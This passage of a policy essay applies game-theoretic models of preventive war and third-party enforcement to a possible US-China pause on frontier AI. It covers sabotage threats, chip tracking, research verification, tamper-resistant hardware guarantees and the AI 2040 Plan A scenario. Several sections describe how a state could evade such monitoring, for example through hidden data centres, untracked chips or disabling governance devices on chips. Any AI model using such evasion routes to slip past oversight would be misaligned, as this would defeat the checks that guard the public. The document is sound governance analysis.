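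Debs and Monteiro's online appendix compares a rival's gain from a new weapon with the cost of building it and the cost of a preventive war. A simplified game based on this shows how often a state might attack a rival that was not arming. Suppose that building the weapon costs the rival 10, a preventive war costs the attacker 20, and the attacker has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a secret programme. If the attacker detects nothing, it will attack only if the chance that the rival is arming, multiplied by the attacker's loss if the rival gets the weapon, is at least 20. In equilibrium, both states act unpredictably. The table compares a weapon that would shift 40 from the attacker to the rival with one that would shift 80.

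| | Weapon shifts 40 | Weapon shifts 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival tries to arm | 67% | 40% |
| Rival completes the weapon | 17% | 5% |
| Attack on a rival that is arming | 50% | 35% |
| Attack on a rival that is not arming | 17% | 45% |

The more powerful weapon leads to fewer attempts to arm but almost three times as many needless attacks. Because the attacker has more to lose, it will strike when it sees a 25 per cent chance that its rival is arming, compared with 50 per cent for the weaker weapon. Better monitoring would prevent both arming and attacks if the chance of detection were at least 75 per cent for the weaker weapon and 87.5 per cent for the stronger one.

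A real government also has to decide when to attack. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that watches a rival's nuclear programme through imperfect intelligence. If there is no deal to stop the programme, the state waits until the bomb seems imminent and then attacks. Luck determines when the programme advances and when the state finds out, so the rival sometimes gets the bomb by surprise, and the state sometimes attacks when the bomb is not imminent.

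Suppose a government plans to attack when it thinks its rival is three months from getting the bomb, but its estimate could be off by six months either way. It might attack when the rival still needed nine months and diplomacy had time to work, or it might still be waiting three months after the rival had succeeded. In the second case, it would probably not attack at all. Bas and Coe prove that in their model, once the rival has the bomb, the other state offers terms that reflect the rival's new strength, and the rival accepts. A state therefore gains from a violation that is discovered too late.

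Bas and Coe report that a programme's progress, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain most past encounters between states seeking the bomb and states that might have attacked them. They also find that delaying a programme or monitoring it more closely can encourage proliferation. This is plausibly because a government confident of a timely warning can wait to act, which makes it safer for its rival to start a programme. In Debs and Monteiro's model, by contrast, clear information deters the rival from arming. The difference may depend on what the information shows. A government can threaten a programme as soon as it knows the programme exists, but it can put off a decision if it knows how far the programme has progressed.

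### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply the idea of preventive attack to AI. They propose that states deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening sabotage, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival seeking dominance could disable the rival's AI project with covert cyberattacks or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in roughly this position. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate and build data centres far from cities.

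The name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" recalls mutual assured destruction, the threat that any nuclear attack would bring a devastating reply. But as Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), nuclear retaliation follows an attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds and so depends on an estimate of its progress. Advances in algorithms are especially hard to see, so states could overlook a real bid for dominance or attack a rival that isn't making one.

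Research on nuclear weapons gives another reason for caution. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a summary of Bas and Coe's work, lists sabotage among the policies that can backfire, because a measure that discourages one state from seeking the bomb may encourage another. Sabotage can also delay a rival's progress without resolving the dispute, and rivals who expect to be sabotaged will probably hide their work better. A government that threatened to bomb a nuclear power's data centres would have to convince its rival that it feared losing the race more than nuclear war.

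The threat of sabotage might work better alongside a treaty. Inspectors could provide evidence of what a rival was doing, and the treaty could define what counted as a bid for dominance. But the threat would worsen the transparency-security trade-off, because the inspectors' reports could also help a rival choose what to sabotage.

### When outsiders promise to intervene

A third party could also punish violations. *The Road to Hell* (Kydd and Straus, 2013) examines whether a stronger outside commitment to intervene would prevent atrocities. Its model concerns mass violence within countries and includes no arms treaty or technology race. It is relevant here because it analyses how a promise of outside enforcement changes what both sides do before anyone breaks a rule.

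In the model in *Subsidizing Rebels, Taxing Atrocities* (Kydd, 2017), a government and a rebel group bargain. If they fail to agree, the government chooses how many atrocities to commit, and a third party then decides whether to intervene. The third party can impose a sanction or join the war, which Kydd assumes it could win on its own.

A stronger commitment to intervene has two opposite effects. Advocates of intervention expect it to deter the government from committing atrocities, and to stop them if deterrence fails. Critics reply that it makes war less harmful to a weak minority and so encourages rebellion, which could lead to more atrocities. Rebels might also provoke atrocities to bring in outsiders. Kydd cites evidence that leaders in Bosnia and Kosovo would not have sought independence through war if they had not expected outside help. Help came slowly in Bosnia and did not win them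 better terms than they had already turned down, but in Kosovo it came quickly and made independence possible.

A small example, not taken from the model, shows how this can happen. Suppose a war would be worth 10 to the rebels if they fought alone and 40 if outsiders helped them, and they expect help half the time. War is then worth an average of 25 to them, so they will refuse any offer below 25. A government that knows this can offer 25 and avoid the war. For this reason, the political scientist Rupen Cetinyan argued that the prospect of intervention should change the terms of a settlement but not the chance of war. But if the government thinks help is unlikely, it may offer only 15, and the rebels will fight.

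Kydd and Straus find that the danger of emboldening the rebels is smaller when the third party is relatively neutral and when decision makers face other costs. In the example, if a more neutral third party would impose a settlement worth 20 to the rebels instead of 40, war would be worth only 15 to them, and they would have less reason to start one. They conclude that, in a well-designed institution, a stronger commitment to end atrocities would on balance reduce them.

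This result does not appear to depend on private information. Kydd and Straus do not mention it in their summary of the argument, and neither Kydd nor Adam Meirowitz and colleagues mention it in their later accounts of the model. Expected intervention can strengthen the rebels' bargaining position even if everyone knows exactly what everyone else wants and can do.

Kydd's later work, including *Penalizing Atrocities* (2022), distinguishes more sharply between punishing the offender and helping the victim. If outsiders support the rebels regardless of what the government does, the government commits more atrocities to offset that support, and the war lasts longer. A penalty tied to atrocities reduces them, although it may also prolong the war by encouraging the rebels to fight on. International courts can usually punish leaders only after they have lost power, which gives guilty leaders a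 reason to hold on to it.

The lessons about neutrality and penalties probably apply to treaties too. If a group of countries promised to help the laggard in a technology race whenever the leader broke a pause, the laggard might bargain harder, or make accusations on weak evidence in the hope of getting help. It would have less reason to do so if the group were equally ready to act against either state, and penalised the officials and companies responsible for a violation rather than strengthening the other side.

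Other features of Kydd and Straus's model do not apply to technology races. Secret research may leave little evidence until it succeeds, whereas atrocities leave victims and witnesses. Outsiders can intervene to stop killings that have begun, but they cannot make a state forget a discovery. The third party in the model is also stronger than the government it punishes.

### Why intervention can defeat itself

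Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Third-Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (2022). They point out that intervention in Kydd and Straus's model cannot affect the weaker side's incentive to arm. In their own model, arming is the first move. A challenger secretly decides whether to arm, and a leader then offers the challenger a share of a prize. If the challenger refuses, they fight.

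Suppose the prize is worth 100 and arming costs 4. If the challenger is armed, war destroys 40 and leaves it with 24. If it is unarmed, war destroys 20 and leaves it with 16. The leader can offer 24, which the challenger will always accept, or risk offering 16, which only an unarmed challenger will accept. The table gives the equilibrium for these illustrative numbers, calculated from the rules in a working-paper version by Meirowitz and colleagues.

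| Intervention | Challenger arms | Leader makes the low offer | War | Expected cost of arming and war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 50% | 8% | 4 |
| Arming costs 6 instead of 4 | 17% | 75% | 13% | 6 |
| War does half as much damage | 41% | 29% | 12% | 4 |
| Arming costs more than 8 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

A sanction that raises the cost of arming from 4 to 6 makes war more likely. The leader feels safer making low offers, which make arming worthwhile, so the challenger arms just as often as before. Halving the damage of war also leads to more fighting, since the challenger then has more to gain from being armed. The extra arming and fighting cancel out the benefit of less destructive wars, so the expected loss stays at 4. This fits Meirowitz and colleagues' conclusion that most interventions leave the expected loss unchanged and mainly alter the terms of peace.

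The last row is more encouraging, because an armed challenger can get at most 8 more than an unarmed one and so will not arm if arming costs more than 8. A strong enough sanction can therefore prevent arming, even though a weak one can be worse than none. In practice, an outsider would struggle to find the right level because it would not know how much the challenger expected to gain.

Inspections without penalties would achieve less. If outside inspectors revealed half of all secret arming before the leader made its offer, the chance of war under the same rules would fall only from 8.3 to 7.1 per cent, and the challenger would arm 29 per cent of the time instead of 17. The leader would respond to a discovery by offering the challenger better terms, so being discovered would not hurt the challenger.

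Meirowitz and colleagues find that some interventions promote peace, such as a promise to add to the challenger's military efforts. If outside help raised an armed challenger's share of what survived a war from 40 to 50 per cent, the chance of war would fall to 7.4 per cent, although the challenger would arm 26 per cent of the time. Such a promise might suit an outsider that cared only about preventing war, but it would be a poor way to enforce a treaty against arming.

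The model covers one challenger and one round of bargaining, and being armed only improves the challenger's chances in war. It leaves out technologies that could cause a disaster by themselves. The danger of weak sanctions in the model is still relevant to a treaty, because outsiders seldom agree on strong ones.

### Who could punish the strongest states?

No outsider could defeat the United States or China the way Kydd and Straus's third party could defeat a government. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions and authorise force, but both countries, as permanent members, can veto its decisions. Great powers can also shield weaker states from punishment. When Russia intervened in Syria on the side of Bashar al-Assad's government, nobody stopped it from turning the war in his favour.

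An outside enforcer would also find it hard to stay neutral. In 2011 the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and NATO's bombing ended only after the regime had fallen. According to Kydd, Russia and China felt that the intervention had gone too far and that others were using the protection of civilians to justify regime change. Neither is likely to give an enforcer broad powers that its rivals could use against it.

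Smaller countries that supply essential equipment could still punish a violator by withholding it, although they would lose business and the violator might find another supplier or learn to make the equipment itself. Fearon notes that in talks among many states, the others can press a reluctant one by threatening to go ahead without it. This would not work against the United States or China, because a treaty to slow the race for advanced AI would achieve little without both of them.

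An outside body would be more useful for establishing facts than for punishing violations. If both sides trusted its inspectors, it could confirm a violation before the injured state responded, which would make a needless attack less likely. It could also clear a state that had been falsely accused. Some proposals would build limits into AI chips to automate part of the enforcement. Without such limits, the injured state would have to punish the violation itself, and the outside body would have to report while there was still time to respond.

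## Could an agreement on frontier AI meet these conditions?

The United States and China lead the race to develop frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Before agreeing to slow down, each would want to know how far apart they are and whether it would notice the other cheating. Each can follow the other's published models fairly well but knows much less about unpublished work in the other's laboratories.

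### How far behind is China?

Most public estimates of the American lead compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which only their developers control. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the lag between them is a rough measure of the lead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

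How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends on the ability measured. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, put the overall lag at four months in May 2026. In October, Lee and Barry found a longer lag in hacking and other cyber skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The British government's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated the lag in such skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A treaty on cyberattacks would therefore start from a different gap than one on general ability.

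These estimates go out of date quickly. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, said in May that China was 6–12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* cut its estimate of the general lag from 6–9 months to 3–5. Amodei's figure may still have been right, since it concerned cyber capabilities, where Lee and Barry found a lag of 6–7 months in October.

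Trends are no more reliable than single estimates. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, to compare the length of task that open and closed models can complete half the time. It found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, with open models 4.4 months behind. At those rates, open models would have caught up in about 11 months. In November, however, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that task length was doubling about every 3.6 months for the leading models. Open models improving at the rate Mozilla found would never catch up with them. At METR's rate, the leading models' task length also grows tenfold in a year, which is a short time for an arms negotiation.

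Published models also understate what the leading laboratories can do. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Suppose that China's public models are three months behind America's, and that the best unreleased models are four months ahead of the public ones in America and one month ahead in China. The real gap is then six months. If the unreleased models were instead one month ahead in America and four in China, the two countries would be level. An outsider who could test only public models would see a three-month gap in both cases.

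The difference matters because the treaties in the earlier theoretical models are very sensitive to the gap. Each government might learn more from tests of the other's unreleased AI systems, but developers most want to protect those systems.

### What inspectors could count

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to monitor because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced machines for printing circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. Inspectors could cut the power to a monitored data centre if they could not establish what its chips were doing.

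Existing chips are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78 per cent) to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributes 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is, and Epoch AI's public catalogue of large data centres, which was never meant to be complete, covers sites with only 15 per cent of the chips.

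Smaller data centres are easier for a state to keep out of an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten measure size in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sites of 10,000 or more are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, while smaller ones increasingly resemble ordinary commercial buildings. If a state does try to hide a site, inspectors cannot rule out one of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

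Whether a secret site of this size matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals to ban training runs above a certain number of calculations, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. The table gives estimates of how long a secret site would take to reach each limit, assuming an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, or about 40 per cent of its rated speed.

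| Largest training run allowed | Site with 10,000 H100-equivalents | Site with 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ calculations | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ calculations | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ calculations | 8 years | 9.5 months |

A loose limit on the computing power used for training gives inspectors months or years to find a secret site before it exceeds the limit, but lets everyone openly train much stronger models than a strict limit would. With a strict limit, a cheat could exceed it before anyone noticed. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed to build a dangerous model, so a limit would have to fall over time to give the same protection. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of a monitoring system to fail.

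Harack and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, they found that states could probably verify many kinds of agreement without speculative new technology, though some would need major investment. Scher and Thiergart (2025) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them into data centres. Remote checks through the chips themselves would be less intrusive, but the technology is not ready. A treaty signed soon would therefore have to rely on more physical access, which states have usually been most reluctant to give.

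### Why research is harder to check

Even if governments could count every chip, an agreement that limited only computing power would still let researchers make AI more capable by finding better algorithms. A later breakout would then need fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments might check a ban on such research.

Researchers can develop new AI methods in very small experiments. Scher cites an analysis of the new methods in two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and some of the most important improvements depend on scale. A secret programme would eventually need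 a larger and more visible set of chips to test its ideas.

Frontier AI researchers are also few enough to monitor. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development. If a treaty made certain research a crime, most of them would probably stop, and Scher informally guesses that total effort would fall to 1 to 10 per cent of its earlier level. This advantage may not last, because AI systems already do a growing share of the research. Monitoring these systems would raise fewer legal objections than monitoring people, but AI systems can be copied, and smaller ones run on ordinary computers.

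Scher lists 28 ways of checking or supporting a ban, several of which depend on people with inside knowledge. Governments could reward whistleblowers as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to informants and their families. Defectors helped to expose the secret Iraqi and Soviet weapons programmes, but a treaty cannot count on one coming forward within the response window.

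Other methods would put inspectors inside the laboratories. The American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978, and a treaty could do the same at leading AI companies. An AI system could check a company's code and report only whether it found violations, which would protect trade secrets much as the X-ray scanner at the Soviet missile factory did. The inspectors would have to be sure that the system had received all the code and that nobody could trick it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand short-notice inspections that the inspected state cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no state has ever done so.

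Scher does not decide which research a treaty should forbid. That choice would affect every method on the list, because an inspector can more easily recognise a new training run than judge whether a mathematical idea will make AI more capable. Safety and capability research often use the same experiments, so honest researchers could easily come under suspicion.

### Chips that enforce the rules

Some researchers hope to build the monitoring into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small security processor that would sit beside an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It could prove facts about what the chip had done, such as the size of a training run, without revealing everything else, and could block certain uses in advance. The paper compares two kinds of agreement that such devices would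 make possible.

In a verification-based agreement, governments respond to what the device reports. A state could still train a forbidden model, but it could not prove that it had complied, and the other side would probably stop complying too. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chip itself blocks forbidden tasks. It might, for instance, prevent a state from training a model above a certain size until the model had passed safety tests. No government could change the rules alone, because the chip would accept new ones only if all or most member states had signed them with cryptographic keys.

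A ruleset would slow an open breakout, because a state leaving the agreement could not switch its existing data centres to forbidden work. It would have to make new chips without the device, which would take time and attract attention. But a secret breakout could be worse. If one state found a way to disable the device on many chips at once, it could race ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted, and it might also veto any change to the rules. Aarne and Petrie therefore think verification alone would probably be more stable. They would prefer a ruleset only if breaking the rules for a few hours could bring a decisive advantage, which they consider unlikely at present.

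Their argument rests on a simple model of two rival blocs. Each compares the existing balance of power with its prospects if it breaks the agreement first and restarts the race. Suppose that the existing balance is worth 1, winning the race is worth v, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. (This is a simplification of their model.) If the first to break the agreement wins with probability p, and the race ends in catastrophe with probability c, then keeping the agreement is better when

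(1 − c)pv ≤ 1.

The table shows how high the risk of catastrophe must be to hold both blocs to the agreement.

| Value of winning (v) | Breaking first gives a 60% chance of winning | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0% | 11% | 26% |
| 2 | 17% | 33% | 44% |
| 3 | 44% | 56% | 63% |

The 11 per cent figure is close to Aarne and Petrie's conclusion that a perceived risk of about 10 per cent could be enough. (They print the assumption about the value of winning as "at least" 1.5, but the argument only works with "at most".) The agreement becomes much harder to hold if governments value winning more highly, or if a secret way round the hardware raises the chance of winning from 75 to 90 per cent. Chips cannot measure how high a rival thinks the risk is or how much it wants to win.

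Nobody has yet built a device that rival governments would trust. Existing security chips protect commercial products against ordinary attackers, and a government would worry that a foreign designer had left a hidden weakness in them. Rivals could design a new device together, or each could supply an overlapping part so that neither had to trust the other's. Inspectors would also have to watch production. If they took apart one device in every thousand, chosen at random, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered devices, but only about a 10 per cent chance of catching a batch of 100. The millions of AI chips already in use have no such device and would need separate monitoring.

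Writing the rules may be harder than building the device. A chip can count calculations, but how dangerous a model is often depends on how people later use it. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect the hardware to block a few clearly defined activities and people to judge the results of safety tests for the rest.

Add-on equipment might be ready sooner. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes devices that inspectors could attach to the outside of existing machines. The owner would declare what the chips were doing, and a separate cluster under the inspectors' control would check the declaration, so neither government would need to trust the other's chips. The designers had broadly agreed on a first version but had not published the details. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a test rig of 16 AI chips on which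 researchers can try to defeat such equipment. The company says that going from two servers to 100,000 chips is an unsolved problem, and that the result is "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a pause is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, published in July 2026. In its announcement, *AI 2040*, the group calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

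In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the two governments reach their agreement in 2029. Each declares its chips and data centres, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models while the two negotiate further. Existing and new chips then move to licensed sites that the other side's auditors can inspect. Training resumes in the early 2030s under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In 2035 they pause development at systems as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on making more powerful ones safe. They restart in 2040, or later if that work is unfinished.

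Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, explained the plan on the *80,000 Hours Podcast* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He wants laboratories to publish almost everything about how they train models but keep customers' conversations private. He also wants the agreement to be reversible. Both countries would keep adding chips while it was in force, so if it were not reversible and collapsed, the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times the computing power.

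Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments adopt the plan. The plan's developers put the chance that governments will adopt something like it at between 5 and 20 per cent. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will completely take over AI research by the end of 2028. If he is right, an agreement in 2029 may come after the most dangerous stage of the race has begun.

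### Would it deter a secret advance?

The plan assumes that investigators can locate about 98.5 per cent of existing chips. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, reports the group's calculation that a country using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to build an AI that could rapidly improve itself. The open projects would also advance until 2035, with far more chips than a secret one.

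This leaves a thin margin, because the agreement runs for 11 years. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of a million missing chips is also closer to 5 per cent of today's total than to 1.5 per cent. If research speeds up with the square root of computing power, as *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes, a project with 5 per cent of the chips would need 5.5 years instead of the ten needed with 1.5 per cent. A project that began in 2029 would finish around the start of the pause. The missing share could well shrink by 2029, since governments can demand sales records that outside researchers cannot see, and most chips in use by then will be new. But a secret project could also use the research that others publish.

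In the main example of *Agreements Have a Clock*, growth in computing power limits cooperation to 18.9 months, well short of a five-year pause. Plan A also tries to address this growth. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of Kokotajlo's interview, each country would build its new data centres where the other could reach them. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada. If one side broke the agreement, the other could destroy that side's new data centres without attacking its home territory. Each might also hold switches that could disable the other's new chips.

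This would make cheating less attractive. In the example from *Agreements Have a Clock*, a state whose rival catches it cheating in time gets a payoff of 1.0, the same as in an open race. If it also lost its newest data centres and its payoff fell to zero, the chance of timely detection needed to deter it would fall from 32 to 22 per cent. But the punishment would not make a secret project easier to find, and it would do little to stop a follower that had already gained a decisive lead.

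The switches are also dangerous, because they make the threat of sabotage a permanent part of the agreement. A government could use them after a false alarm or in a dispute unrelated to AI. A state that feared this might build hidden spare capacity at home. Aarne and Petrie discuss chip licences that would stay valid as long as any one of several major states renewed them. This would prevent a single rival from switching off another's data centres, but it would also prevent the victim of a violation from acting alone to punish the violator.

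### Would both sides open their laboratories?

Money should not be the main obstacle to monitoring. According to the summary that Rodriguez and Cox published with the interview, the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. These estimates come from people who favour the plan, but even a cost several times higher would be small compared with what the companies spend on chips.

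Protecting military secrets during inspections is a greater difficulty, because AI appears to belong in Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone" of widely used technologies whose military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. Moving chips to sites used only for training AI could ease the problem, because inspectors there would learn little about missiles or submarines. But armed forces will increasingly run AI on their own chips, and the parties would have to include those chips in the agreement or trust that nobody used them for training.

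Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports research transparency, arguing that governments could learn which practices are frightening and stop them. Transparency could also give both governments the same evidence about the risk, making each more confident that the other really wants restraint. But the leader would lose much of its advantage by publishing its research. Kokotajlo welcomes this because he wants other countries and companies to catch up and dislikes the idea of a few people controlling the best systems. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader far ahead prefers to keep its discoveries to itself, so an American government would have to be very worried about catastrophe to accept Plan A's terms.

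China's reasons for joining are easier to see. Astral Codex Ten points out that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Aarne and Petrie similarly expect a leader to prefer keeping its advantage and promising not to threaten other states, while a laggard would rather preserve the balance of power. They add that a laggard has the most influence before it falls too far behind.

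Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so it would slow too. The follower in *Agreements Have a Clock* also depends on the leader's ideas, but the paper finds that some domestic rules could raise the worldwide risk. A rule that slows the leader mainly in the last stage of development lets the follower catch up when the systems are most dangerous. Limits that spread the delay more evenly avoid this. So do measures that keep the follower from learning the leader's methods, but these would be hard to combine with publishing all research.

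### Who would decide that someone had cheated?

Plan A explains how to collect evidence in more detail than how to judge it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes its openness about how developers train AI but objects that the agreement has no procedures for making decisions. If inspectors found a site using more electricity than its declared work should need, somebody would have to decide whether this was an accounting mistake, how long the site had to explain it, and whether the other country could disable anything in the meantime. During the pause, the two governments would also have to agree that AI had become safe enough for a restart, and either might gain by disagreeing.

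Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* disputes the claim that the agreement works without trust. The two governments would still have to trust the initial declarations of chip numbers, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. Friedman also notes that the plan's own assessment describes core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Astral Codex Ten says the necessary technology could be ready in one or two years. Both could be right, since prototypes may come quickly while equipping nearly every AI data centre worldwide takes much longer.

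Supporters reply that the plan does not assume the agreement will last for ever. Astral Codex Ten cites the end of New START and the short life of the nuclear deal with Iran as reasons to finish the safety research within a decade or two. Kokotajlo adds that the two governments would need constant contact, and compares this to American and Soviet staff planning the war against Germany while the Soviet Union was spying on the Manhattan Project. Rivals who distrust each other can work together closely, but the United States and the Soviet Union had a common enemy that both were sure was dangerous. American and Chinese leaders would have to be as sure of the danger of uncontrolled AI.

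### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about advanced AI, but they have agreed on very little in writing. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The channel could be useful even before a treaty exists. If an AI system from one country broke into computers in the other, a quick explanation might keep the victim from mistaking an accident for an attack. But the channel would give neither government a way to check the other's explanation.

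Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". According to Voice of America, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement.

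Either leader could make such statements without meaning them, but they are some evidence of a change, because both leaders have now told their own officials and the public that the other side is worth negotiating with. No published terms yet provide for the intrusive monitoring that Vaynman expects rivals to demand.

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from the Prime Minister's Office, lists human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use among the compact's subjects. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could give them common definitions of an incident or an independent check before they negotiate limits of their own. It remains a proposal,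 and Burnham has not said what would happen to a country that failed to disclose an incident.
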